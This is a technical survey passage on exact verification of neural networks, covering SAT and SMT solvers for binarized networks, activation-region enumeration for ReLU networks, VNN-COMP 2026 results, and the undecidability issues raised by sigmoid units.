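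For the rectangle [1.5, 2.8] × [0, 1], α can be the input (x₁, x₂). As in the tree search, only unit 3 causes a split, which gives one star for the pattern 1110 and one for 1100. The first star's inequalities on α describe the triangle with corners (1.5, 0), (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), which contains every violation in the rectangle. A solver that stops at the first counterexample would return only one of these violations.

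After a layer of threshold units, each star consists of a single bit pattern and the cell that produces it. For a pure threshold network, the method therefore lists the same cells as the tree search in the previous section. It is more useful when a network mixes step units with ReLU units, because a star can also represent ReLU outputs that vary within a cell.

Antal and colleagues split a star into two parts, one where the total is below the step and one where it is at or above the step. Their stars allow only non-strict inequalities, so a star cannot exactly represent the lower part when that part does not include its boundary, and inputs on a boundary need separate treatment. In theory, the exact method also works for unbounded input regions, but their software does not support them.

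The number of stars can grow exponentially with the number of units. A faster but inexact variant keeps a single star and encloses both outputs of each unit in a trapezoid. Antal and colleagues compared the two variants on eight ReLU networks for drone control, checking two properties on each. The exact method settled 12 of the 16 cases within 48 hours, proving nine properties and refuting three. The approximate method took less than two minutes per case but proved none. The team also tested a thermostat and a sonar classifier whose networks include step-like units.

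### SMT solving with a case split on the sign

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for another kind of constraint, in this case linear inequalities. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended the ReLU verifier Reluplex to the sign function, which gives 1 if its input is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A sign unit is a threshold unit that outputs −1 instead of 0.

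The solver receives the network, linear inequalities for X and linear inequalities for the forbidden output. It treats each unit's total and output as separate variables and proceeds as follows:

1. It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the sign function.
2. If a unit's output does not match the sign of its total, it corrects the output and repairs any linear constraints that this breaks.
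3. If repeated corrections do not lead to a solution, it splits one unit into two cases. In one case the total is at least 0 and the output is 1. In the other the total is at most −ε and the output is −1.
4. If one case leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other.

Suppose the solver looks for an input in [1.5, 2.8] × [0, 1] on which the example network outputs 1, which requires unit 3 to fire. It might start at (2.5, 0.5), where unit 3's total is −1. Switching the unit off breaks the condition on the network's output, and switching it back on contradicts the total, so the solver could keep alternating between these two corrections. In the case where the total must be at least 0, the linear constraints force the solver to move the input, for example to (1.5, 0), which is a counterexample.

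Amir and colleagues state that the method is sound and complete if ε is small enough. As with big-M inequalities, a proof for a fixed ε does not cover inputs that make a total fall between −ε and 0.

Splitting every unit would produce exponentially many linear programs, so the solver tries to fix units in advance. It encloses each sign unit in the same trapezoid that Antal and colleagues use, which is also what relaxing the big-M inequalities gives when their constants are as tight as possible. One of the paper's examples adds the outputs of two sign units with totals 3x + 1 and −4x + 2, for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2 on the sum, and the trapezoids give −8/9. Since the sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, the trapezoid bound proves that it is never negative.

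### Experiments with real-valued inputs

Amir and colleagues tested their solver on binarized networks, in which weights and unit outputs take only two values. Such networks are used on small devices because the networks need little memory and computation. The first test network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 90% accuracy. It had 784 real-valued inputs and six blocks, four with 50 units and two with 10. The first block had no sign function, so thresholding began in the second block, whose 50 units allow up to 2⁵⁰ output patterns.

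In each of the 500 test cases, the solver had to determine whether changing every pixel by at most a given amount could change the network's answer. On eight cores and with a limit of 5,000 seconds per case, it settled 458 of them using an improved strategy that splits on the sign units. With a default strategy that splits the ranges of the inputs instead, it settled only 218. The improved strategy gives priority to units in early layers whose possible totals are spread evenly around zero, so that the two subproblems created by each split are about equally hard.

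Only some of the 458 cases test small perturbations. The allowed changes ranged from 0.1 to 15, and half of the cases used 1 or more. The paper gives pixel brightness as a number between 0 and 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any black pixel white.

The second test used changes of at most 0.3 and a small image classifier with two convolutional blocks, trained on pictures of clothing. This network also took the maximum over groups of values, which the earlier SAT-based methods could not handle directly. With a limit of two hours per case, the solver settled 203 of 300 cases. It proved robustness in 138, taking nine seconds on average, and found counterexamples in 65, taking about 22 minutes on average. Although the network was only 71% accurate, both tests show that exact search can succeed with hundreds of real-valued inputs, where the bounds on the number of cells are too high to expect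 to list them all.

### When geometry becomes Boolean logic

SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula can be true. They know nothing about hyperplanes, so an exact SAT encoding needs inputs with finitely many values. For a binarized network with inputs of −1 and 1, each unit then only has to count. An input adds 1 to the total if it matches the sign of its weight and subtracts 1 if it doesn't, so with n inputs the weighted sum is

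2 × (number of matches) − n.

In a binarized network, a unit with five inputs that fires when its weighted sum is at least 0.3 needs at least 2.65 matches between inputs and weights, so at least three. These networks usually also rescale each sum with batch normalization, but this only changes the threshold and, sometimes, the direction of the inequality.

Verification also reduces to logic when inputs have more than two levels. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step and represent it with a thermometer code, in which one bit might mean "at least 0.2" and the next "at least 0.4". Geometrically, each bit is a threshold unit on a single input, so the hyperplanes are axis-aligned and the cells are boxes. A bit pattern is possible exactly when no pixel has a higher bit on and a lower bit off. Short logical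 clauses can rule out the impossible patterns, so no linear programs are necessary.

A proof covers every real input in X if the deployed system rounds its inputs the same way the check does, because each input then becomes one of the checked values. Otherwise, the proof covers only the checked values. For example, the only whole-number point in the rectangle [1.5, 2.8] × [0.1, 1] is (2, 1), where the example network outputs 0. A check restricted to whole numbers would report that the network never outputs 1 in the rectangle, although it does at (1.5, 0.1).

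Rounding pixel values coarsely also makes verification easier. For robust training, Jia and Rinard suggest a rounding step of twice the allowed perturbation, which leaves six brightness levels per pixel when the perturbation is 0.1.

### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver needs the network as a list of clauses, each a set of literals of which at least one must be true. Narodytska and colleagues translate each counting condition with a sequential counter. A new variable r(i, j) means that at least j of the first i literals are true, which holds if

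- at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or
- at least j − 1 of them are true and literal i is also true.

This translation is exact but large. The formulas for their networks contained about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average.

The solver then repeats three steps, which Jia and Rinard describe. It guesses the value of a variable. It works out what follows, for example that the last undecided literal of a clause must be true if all the others are false. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver traces it back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. If the cause was y₁ = 1, y₇ = 0 and y₉ = 1, the new clause is "not y₁, or y₇, or not y₉", which rules out an eighth of all assignments. The search ends when the solver finds an assignment that satisfies every clause or derives a contradiction that depends on no guesses.

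### From Boolean encodings to certified answers

Narodytska and colleagues tested their encoding on digit classifiers with four internal blocks, one of 200 units and three of 100, which first reduced each pixel to a single bit. They checked 200 correctly classified images from each of three datasets, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The table shows how many images three methods settled when each pixel value could change by at most 1:

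| Images | Integer programming | SAT | SAT in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 130 | 180 | 171 |
| Rotated digits | 125 | 179 | 197 |
| Digits on a picture background | 143 | 191 | 191 |

The method in the last column first finds an output pattern that the first block can produce, then checks whether the remaining blocks turn it into a wrong answer. If they don't, the solver identifies the bits responsible and excludes every other pattern that contains them. When larger changes were allowed, most of the cases it settled were not proofs of robustness. For digits on a picture background, it proved robustness for 138 images at a maximum change of 1, but for only four at a maximum change of 5.

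Jia and Rinard made the solver handle counting conditions directly, without translating them into clauses. It tracks how many literals are true and how many are false, and uses these counts to infer the rest. For example, if a unit must fire and needs three of its five inputs to match, and two already fail to match, the other three must match. This made the solver more than a hundred times faster than an unmodified one.

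They also trained networks to be easier to verify. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, spreading the zero weights more evenly across the layers cut the average solving time on 40 images from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, with almost the same accuracy. On a larger network, training the units to use low count thresholds cut the average time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

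Their experiments compared the binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same layout:

| Dataset, largest change per pixel, network | Binarized: time per image | Binarized: share proved correct and robust | Real-valued: time per image | Real-valued: share proved correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1, small | 0.016 s | 89.3% | 5.5 s | 94.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3, small | 0.015 s | 66.4% | 7.1 s | 80.7% |
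| CIFAR10, 8/255, large | 0.18 s | 22.6% | 422 s | 19.8% |

The solver finished every case for the binarized networks. The real-valued figures come from an earlier paper, which tested the large network on only 1,000 images and failed to settle 5.4% of them in time. The comparison shows that binarized networks can be much faster to verify if engineers design them for that purpose, but not that changing the solver would make a network trained in the usual way easy to verify.

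The most recent of these solvers also produces evidence for its answers. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the counting conditions into a modern SAT solver and tested it on 960 cases with Boolean inputs, in which an attacker can flip a limited number of input bits. With proof production turned off, it solved each case within 75 seconds, while Jia and Rinard's solver took up to 309 seconds.

In 125 of the 960 cases, no violation exists. For these, Yang and colleagues also had their solver write a proof log for a separate program to check, and compared it with two general solvers, with a limit of 500 seconds:

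| Representation of a unit | Cases solved | Cases with a checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| Linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| Built-in counting condition | 125 | 124 |

Developing the proof logs revealed a bug in the solver that could make it derive wrong conclusions about units. The bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

The other 835 cases all contain at least one violation. To gauge how often the network fails, Yang and colleagues also estimated the number of violating inputs. They obtained checked estimates for 827 of the 960 cases, each designed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. These results concern bits, so they apply to a real-valued sensor only if the specification includes its conversion into bits.

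### Why one conflict can replace many regions

A solver can discard patterns that are geometrically impossible and patterns that occur but cannot violate the property. The example's output unit cannot fire if b₁ and b₄ are both 0, because b₂ and b₃ add at most 2 to a sum that has to reach 5/2. In a search for output 1, this conflict removes a quarter of all patterns, including three of the ten that occur, all of which would have to be visited if the cells were listed.

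Li and colleagues extract short geometric conflicts from failed guesses. Their solver looks for each conflict in the first layer where the guessed pattern becomes impossible. In deeper layers, the conflict may depend on the outputs of earlier layers, so the new constraint applies only when those outputs are the same. In their experiments, this made the search up to 13.41 times faster and cut the number of guesses by up to 87.6% compared with standard methods.

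They also prove a bound on the number of failed guesses. For a first layer of n threshold units and m inputs, it is at most

2C(n, 1) + 4C(n, 2) + … + 2^(m+1) C(n, m + 1),

because each failure excludes a new combination of at most m + 1 bits. With 50 units and two inputs, this allows 161,800 failed guesses, each of which may require dozens of linear programs. The tree search in the previous section needs at most 20,875 linear programs in total. The advantage of learning from conflicts is therefore that it often stops far below its bound, and with few inputs, listing the cells can have the better guarantee.

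With many inputs, all known methods still take exponential time in the worst case, because a CNF network can encode any satisfiability problem. Solvers that only learn clauses provably need exponentially many steps on some formulas, such as the one stating that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes with at most one per hole. Haken proved in 1985 that any refutation of such a formula that only combines clauses grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

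The same problem is easy to solve with linear inequalities if the network has one unit per hole that checks whether the hole contains at most one pigeon. For each pigeon and hole, one bit records whether the pigeon is in that hole. Once the units' constants are rounded to whole numbers, the eleven conditions for the pigeons require these bits to add up to at least 11, while the ten conditions for the holes allow at most 10, so the relaxed linear program is infeasible before any branching.

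## ReLU networks: still exact, but with many more half-spaces

Several of these solvers grew out of tools for ReLU networks. When a ReLU unit's total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise, it is off and outputs 0. A network of these units is continuous, so it cannot output 1 on a region and 0 everywhere else. Along any path out of the region, its output would have to pass through the values between 1 and 0.

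For any threshold c, the inputs on which a ReLU network's output is at least c still form a polyhedral set. This set has a DNF and a CNF, and linear programs can check it exactly. However, its half-spaces are generally not those of the first layer, and there can be exponentially more of them than units.

### Replacing the step with a ramp

Two ReLU units can imitate a threshold unit. Pan and Srikumar (2015), in *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks*, use a steep ramp, which for outputs of 0 and 1 is

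ramp(z) = (ReLU(z + ε) − ReLU(z − ε)) / 2ε.

The ramp is 0 when z is at most −ε, 1 when z is at least ε, and rises linearly in between. It differs from the threshold unit only on the strip where z lies between −ε and ε. A smaller ε narrows the strip but never removes it, and at z = 0 the ramp always gives 1/2.

A proof about the threshold network does not cover the ramp network inside these strips. For instance, the example network with four hidden units always outputs 1 on the unit square. If ramps replace its hidden units and the output unit keeps its threshold, this property fails at the corner (0, 0), however small ε is. Units 1 and 2 have totals of zero there, so their ramps give 1/2 each, while unit 3 gives 1 and unit 4 gives 0. The output unit's total is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 − 5/2 = −1/2, so the network outputs 0. A ramp that reaches 1 at z = 0 would fix this, but its strip would lie entirely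 on the side where the threshold unit gives 0.

Properties that hold with some margin can still hold after the change. On the rectangle [2.2, 2.8] × [0, 1], the totals of units 3 and 4 are at most −0.2. If ε is at most 0.2, both ramps are exactly 0 there. The output unit's total is then at most 1 + 1 − 5/2 = −1/2, so the network still never outputs 1 in the rectangle.

### Ten ReLU units, 1,023 half-spaces

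Let s be the sum ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₖ), and consider the inputs for which s is at least 1. Each term is the larger of 0 and xᵢ, so s equals the largest total that one can get by adding up some of the inputs and leaving out the rest. It reaches 1 exactly when some non-empty group of inputs adds up to at least 1. With two inputs, this means

x₁ ≥ 1 or x₂ ≥ 1 or x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty groups, so the set is a union of 2ᵏ − 1 half-spaces. None of them is redundant, because each contains a point that no other half-space contains. For a group of j inputs, one such point has each input in the group equal to 1/j and every other input equal to −1. The inputs in the group sum to exactly 1, so the point is in that group's half-space. Any other group either leaves out one of these inputs or includes a −1, so its sum is below 1 and the point is outside its half-space.

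Near this point, the set's boundary is the hyperplane on which the group sums to 1. Khalife and colleagues showed that later threshold layers cannot create boundaries, so an equivalent threshold network of any depth needs a first-layer unit for each of these hyperplanes. For k = 10, a threshold network therefore needs at least 1,023 first-layer units to match a ReLU network with ten hidden units.

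Pan and Srikumar prove a general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They first move the size of each output weight into its hidden unit, so that every output weight is 1 or −1. Let aᵢ be the total of hidden unit i and w₀ the output unit's constant. The output is at least zero if and only if there is a set S of units with weight 1 such that, for every set T of units with weight −1,

w₀ + (sum of aᵢ over S) − (sum of aᵢ over T) ≥ 0.

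"There is a set S" is an OR over the choices of S, and "for every set T" is an AND over the choices of T, so this is a DNF. With p units of weight 1 and q of weight −1, it has 2^p cells with up to 2^q half-spaces each. Swapping the two phrases gives an equivalent CNF with 2^q clauses. The swap, which usually changes a statement's meaning, is valid here because the best choice of S is always the set of units that are on, whatever T is.

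They also show when the exponential size is unavoidable. If a ReLU network with n hidden units has output weights that all share the same sign, a threshold network with one hidden layer of 2ⁿ − 1 units can always reproduce its decisions. For every n above 1, if there are at least n inputs, some of these ReLU networks need all 2ⁿ − 1 threshold units. The sum above is an example.

The number of half-spaces increases less when the network has fewer inputs. Ten hidden units with two inputs divide the plane into at most 56 regions, and within each region the output is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each region therefore adds at most one new boundary line. Adding the ten lines on which the hidden units switch gives at most 66 lines, so 66 first-layer threshold units are enough.

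Verification can also be easier than the number of half-spaces suggests. To prove that s is always at least 1 on X, one can introduce a variable yᵢ for each input, with yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ xᵢ. The property fails somewhere on X exactly when the yᵢ can sum to less than 1. For ten inputs, one linear program can check this with 21 inequalities plus those of X, even though the threshold version has 1,023 half-spaces. Proving that s never reaches 1 is harder. One can solve a linear program for each half-space, but no shortcut is likely to work for every X, because the inequalities of X can encode the clauses of a satisfiability problem.

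An engineer might try to avoid the conversion by training a threshold network to copy the ReLU network's answers. Pan and Srikumar tried something similar, using very steep smooth units instead of threshold units. They labelled 10,000 examples with each of six random ReLU networks, which had 3 or 10 hidden units. New ReLU networks of the same size learned the labels with low error, but networks with the same number of steep units did not. Using 2ⁿ steep units improved the results for the networks with 10 hidden units, but the error stayed large for those with 3. Training did not find the right function, although networks with 2ⁿ steep units can represent it.

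### Verification one activation region at a time

An activation region is a convex set of inputs on which each ReLU unit stays either on or off. With these states fixed, a network of any depth is a single affine function, which a verifier can find by multiplying out the weights of the units that are on.

A second layer can add new cuts. Take s = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), add a second-layer unit h = ReLU(s − 1), and let the output be g = s − 2h. The second-layer unit switches where s = 1. This is a bent line with three straight parts, which lie on x₁ = 1, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 1. It bends where it crosses the boundaries of the first-layer units. Altogether there are seven activation regions:

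| First-layer units that are on | Output if h is off | Output if h is on |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | impossible |
| only the unit for x₁ | x₁ | 2 − x₁ |
| only the unit for x₂ | x₂ | 2 − x₂ |
| both | x₁ + x₂ | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

With threshold units, the same two first-layer boundaries would give only four regions, no matter how many layers followed. The ReLU version with k inputs has 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 regions, which is 2,047 when k = 10.

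To prove that g never exceeds 1, one solves a linear program for each region that intersects X. In the region where both first-layer units and h are on, for example, the program maximizes 2 − x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. The maximum is 1, and g does not exceed 1 in any other region, so the bound holds for every input in X. If the limit were 0.9, the same program would return a counterexample such as (1, 0).

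The same regions give the exact set of possible outputs. If X is bounded, the part of X in each region is a polytope, which is a bounded convex set with flat sides. An affine function maps a polytope to another polytope, so the output set is a finite union of polytopes. If the network has a single output, each of these polytopes is an interval.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions, has become the standard test for such methods. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

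The standard benchmark applies four properties to all 45 networks and each of six more to a single network, for a total of 186 cases. Showing that a network never issues a certain advisory requires one linear program per region, to test whether that advisory can have the lowest score. Showing that it always issues the advisory requires four programs per region, one for each competing score. In the original experiments, some cases took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per case.

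Geometric tools differ mainly in how they store the regions. Some store each region's corners and edges. When a new hyperplane cuts the region, a new corner appears on every edge whose ends lie on opposite sides of it, so the tool can update the region without solving a linear program. Researchers applied this idea to the ACAS Xu networks using face lattices, which record how a polytope's corners, edges and sides fit together. With many inputs, a region can have very many corners. For example, a ten-dimensional box has 20 sides but 1,024 corners. SyReNN avoids this problem by computing a network's exact linear pieces only along lines or on two-dimensional slices of the input space.

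### Hyperlyve's search across region boundaries

The newest geometric tool in this line is Hyperlyve. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, introduced it in May for networks with one hidden layer. A later paper from the same group, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), also titled *Hyperlyve*, extends it to deep networks. The deep version works layer by layer:

1. It takes a region in which all units of the earlier layers keep their state. Inside this region, each unit of the next layer switches along a single hyperplane, if it switches at all.
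2. It finds one smaller region between these hyperplanes and determines its sides.
3. It crosses each side that does not belong to the larger region by reversing the corresponding inequality. A small linear program then looks for the largest ball that fits on the other side. If the ball has practically no size, the tool assumes that there is no region there.
4. It repeats this from every new region, and then passes each region on to the next layer.

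The search reaches every smaller region because the larger region is convex. A straight path between two smaller regions stays inside the larger one, and one can choose the path to cross only one hyperplane at a time. Different larger regions share only boundaries, so separate processors can search them without a shared list of visited regions.

Crossing only a region's sides saves a lot of computation. When hyperplanes divide an m-dimensional space, a region has at most 2m sides on average. With five inputs, that means crossing about ten sides per region, whereas testing every unit in an ACAS Xu layer would take 50 tests. But finding the sides takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect methods based on linear programs to work better when there are many inputs.

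They compared Hyperlyve with RPM and Relucent, the only other tools they know of that list the exact inequalities of every region. The table shows five of the eight test networks, with times in seconds and a limit of one hour:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | timeout | timeout | 77.6 |
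| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | timeout | timeout | 940.2 |

The speed-up of more than 150 times claimed in the paper's summary is only over Relucent on the ACAS Xu network. On the same network, RPM took about 44 times as long as Hyperlyve. On three of the eight networks, all with fewer than 1,000 regions, one of the older tools was faster than Hyperlyve.

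The region counts are far below the theoretical upper bounds. The ACAS Xu network's 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns, and the bound by Froese and colleagues, which takes the number of inputs into account, is still on the order of 10⁵¹. Listing 39,835 regions takes seconds, and solving four linear programs for each region would take less than three minutes at a thousand programs per second.

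Networks with one hidden layer can come much closer to the maximum number of regions. One that Wayment and colleagues tested, with four inputs and 80 hidden units, has 1,021,050 regions, about 61% of the maximum for its size. Neither the number of units nor the number of inputs is enough to predict how many regions a network has.

### Proving stability region by region

The group built Hyperlyve to prove that controlled systems are stable, for example that a robot arm returns to its resting position. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves. Here a ReLU network V learns this function, and the verifier must show that V meets these conditions throughout a given region.

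Positivity is easy to check once the activation regions are known. V is affine on each region, so it takes its smallest value at a corner. It is therefore enough to check that V is positive at every corner other than the resting point.

The second condition is harder because the system's equations of motion are usually nonlinear. But V has a constant gradient within each region, so the tool only has to bound the equations of motion there. A verifier that treats the whole domain at once has to bound the equations and the network together, and these bounds quickly become loose.

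The first paper checks this condition with an optimizer that samples points. The optimizer is guaranteed to find the worst point only as the sampling becomes infinitely dense, so this check is not exact. The comparison with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier discussed below, is therefore not entirely fair. For one valid function with 80 units and 876,655 regions, Hyperlyve finished in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN had neither proved nor refuted any of the conditions after two hours.

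The deep version replaces the sampling with guaranteed bounds and splits a region further whenever the bounds are too loose. It leaves out a cube extending a millionth of a unit in each direction from the resting point, because rounding makes the condition impossible to check there.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared this version with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which came first and second in the 2026 competition. For a two-joint robot arm, Hyperlyve proved the conditions in 143 seconds, while the other two reached the one-hour limit. For epidemic models with seven to ten inputs, Hyperlyve took just over three seconds, and the others again ran out of time. Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system, a standard example in differential equations, taking 8.4 seconds to Hyperlyve's 11.7.

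The tool's own developers obtained these results on small networks, with at most 48 hidden units. The networks also suit enumeration because the training method makes the boundaries of all first-layer units pass through the resting point, so this layer creates far fewer regions than it otherwise could. For the model with ten inputs, the paper reports a network with only 107 regions.

Listing every region also helps during training, because the training procedure can then correct all the faulty regions at once. For an early, faulty function for the Lorenz system, all three tools found a counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve went on to find one in each of 221 faulty regions within 12 seconds, while the other two tools stopped after the first.

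### Bounding many regions at once

Most general verifiers bound each ReLU unit's output between simple linear functions instead of listing the regions. They split the problem only when the resulting bound is too weak.

The network g = s − 2h shows how much this can save. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic finds that s lies between 0 and 2 and h between 0 and 1, so it can only show that g is at most 2. But ReLU(z) is always at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since h = ReLU(s − 1), this gives

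g ≤ s − 2α(s − 1).

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 2, but with α = 1/2 it equals 1 for every s. A single inequality therefore proves the bound without checking any of the seven regions. The same proof works for ten inputs, where there are 2,047 regions.

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, searches for good slopes automatically on a graphics processor. If the best bound is still too weak, it splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case and computes new bounds for each. If it keeps splitting until every unit is fixed, each remaining case is a single activation region or an impossible pattern. Enumeration is thus the worst case of this method, which succeeds when it can stop much earlier.

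The difficulty depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. It does this by replacing units that never switch with units that do. For example, a unit that is always on and has total z gives the same result as

c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

If z can be above or below c, both new units switch at z = c. This adds a boundary and increases the number of activation regions, although the function is the same affine function on both sides. A verifier that treats every activation pattern separately therefore does unnecessary work.

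### What the 2026 competition shows

VNN-COMP compares verifiers each year on common networks and properties. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026 the organisers also tightened how they treat rounding errors in counterexamples. They listed 13 tools, of which these are the most relevant here:

| Place | Tool | Main method |
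|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds with splitting, star sets and integer programming |
| 3 | PyRAT | set-based bounds with splitting |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | learning from conflicts, with bounds to detect them |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, from approximate to exact |
| 9 | SuperSimple | search for counterexamples, then linear bounds without splitting |
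| 11 | nnenum | star sets with several levels of approximation |

nnenum comes closest to plain enumeration, because it splits its star sets where units switch. Its eleventh place is only weak evidence against that approach, however. The final score gives every benchmark the same weight, and nnenum entered only 12 of the 24 in the main track, so it gave up half of the available points. It also ran without a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool for teaching and comparison, entered every benchmark and finished two places higher even though it never splits a unit.

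The design of the better-placed tools is stronger evidence. The top four all rely on bounds that cover many regions at once. NNV first tests sample inputs, then tries two approximate methods, and computes the exact set of outputs only if these fail. Vibecheck's methods also include star sets. Exact geometry is therefore still useful, but mainly for cases left open by methods that need less computation. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write the tool over two months.

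Tools need more than one method because the benchmarks vary so widely. The networks range from synthetic ones with about 100 parameters to the image classifier VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Even for VGG16, some properties let only one input value vary, so X is a line segment and a tool can follow it from one region to the next. Other properties let all the values vary, which makes listing every region infeasible. The main track also includes three binarized networks for recognising traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT entered this benchmark too, although its networks use sign units.

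In a larger test, Konstantin Kaulen ran the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers trained with the intention of making them provably robust, with 10,000 properties per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It settled 57,006 of the 60,000 cases, or about 95%. On the hardest network, a wide convolutional classifier for small colour images, 14.3% of the cases remained open. Ladner and colleagues report these results as background to the competition's new benchmark, which consists of difficult cases from these networks.

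## Sigmoid and other smooth activations: regions with curved boundaries

A ReLU network may need a huge number of half-spaces, but the number is always finite. With smooth units, no finite number is usually enough. The best-known smooth unit is the sigmoid, which turns a total z into

s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid s(z) is close to 0 when the total z is very negative, 1/2 at z = 0, and close to 1 when z is large and positive. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = 2s(2z) − 1, has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1.

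### One unit gives a flat boundary, two usually a curved one

A single sigmoid compared with a limit still gives a half-space. The sigmoid always increases, so one can invert it. For a limit c between 0 and 1, s(z) ≥ c exactly when

z ≥ ln(c / (1 − c)).

For example, when c = 3/4, the condition σ(z) ≥ c is equivalent to z ≥ ln 3, or about 1.0986. A sigmoid at the end of a threshold or ReLU network therefore adds little difficulty, because one can remove it and adjust the limit.

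Now take a network with two inputs and the output s(x₁) + s(x₂), and ask where the output is at least 1.5. Writing u = e^(x₁) and v = e^(x₂) turns the two sigmoids into u/(1 + u) and v/(1 + v). Multiplying out the condition gives

(u − 1)(v − 1) ≥ 4.

Since u and v are positive, this requires both to be above 1, so both inputs must be positive. The boundary passes through (ln 3, ln 3), where u − 1 and v − 1 are both 2, and through (ln 2, ln 5), where they are 1 and 4. The curve approaches both axes but never reaches them. As x₁ shrinks towards 0, x₂ grows without limit along the boundary, from about 3.66 at x₁ = 0.1 to about 5.99 at x₁ = 0.01.

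No finite set of half-spaces describes this region exactly. The boundary of a polyhedral set lies on finitely many lines, but this region's boundary curves everywhere and meets any straight line in at most two points, so finitely many lines can't cover it.

Whether the boundary is curved also depends on the limit. If the limit is 1 instead of 1.5, the same calculation gives uv ≥ 1, which is the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The curvature cancels here because s(−z) = 1 − s(z), but such cancellations are rare.

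### From a sigmoid network to a formula with exponentials

Without half-spaces, linear programs can no longer give an exact answer. One can still write the verification question as a formula. Suppose the property is that s(x₁) + s(x₂) stays below 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. With y₁ and y₂ for the outputs of the two units, a violation is a solution of

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- (e^(x₁) + 1) · y₁ = e^(x₁)
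- (e^(x₂) + 1) · y₂ = e^(x₂)
- y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.5

No solution exists here, because the largest possible sum is 2s(1), or about 1.462. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses the same translation for networks of any depth. Each sigmoid adds one equation of this form, with the unit's total in place of x₁. Each ReLU unit adds a choice between two linear cases.

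Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". He also asked whether this remains true when statements may contain the exponential function, and this question has been open since the 1950s. If an algorithm that also handles the exponential function exists, it can verify every sigmoid network.

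It is hard to tell whether a network's largest output exactly equals the limit. A computer can calculate the output to a thousand digits, and if any digit differs from the limit, the case is settled. If all thousand agree, the two numbers may be equal or may differ in a later digit. For polynomials, a finite number of digits is enough because there are known bounds on how close two different values can be. Nobody has proved such a general bound for exponentials. The problem can arise even at a single input. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that it may be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger, so even checking a proposed counterexample can be a problem.

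Isac and colleagues also prove a converse. An algorithm that verifies every network built from four kinds of unit would answer Tarski's question. The four are ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common unit called NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(z) + 1). The proof uses these units to build a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, it takes inputs a and b with s(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

ln x = a − 2b + ln(x + 1).

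At x = 1/2, for example, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and ln 1.5 is about 0.405. These values give about −0.693, the logarithm of 1/2. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a network can now express products of positive numbers. A few further cases cover zero and negative numbers.

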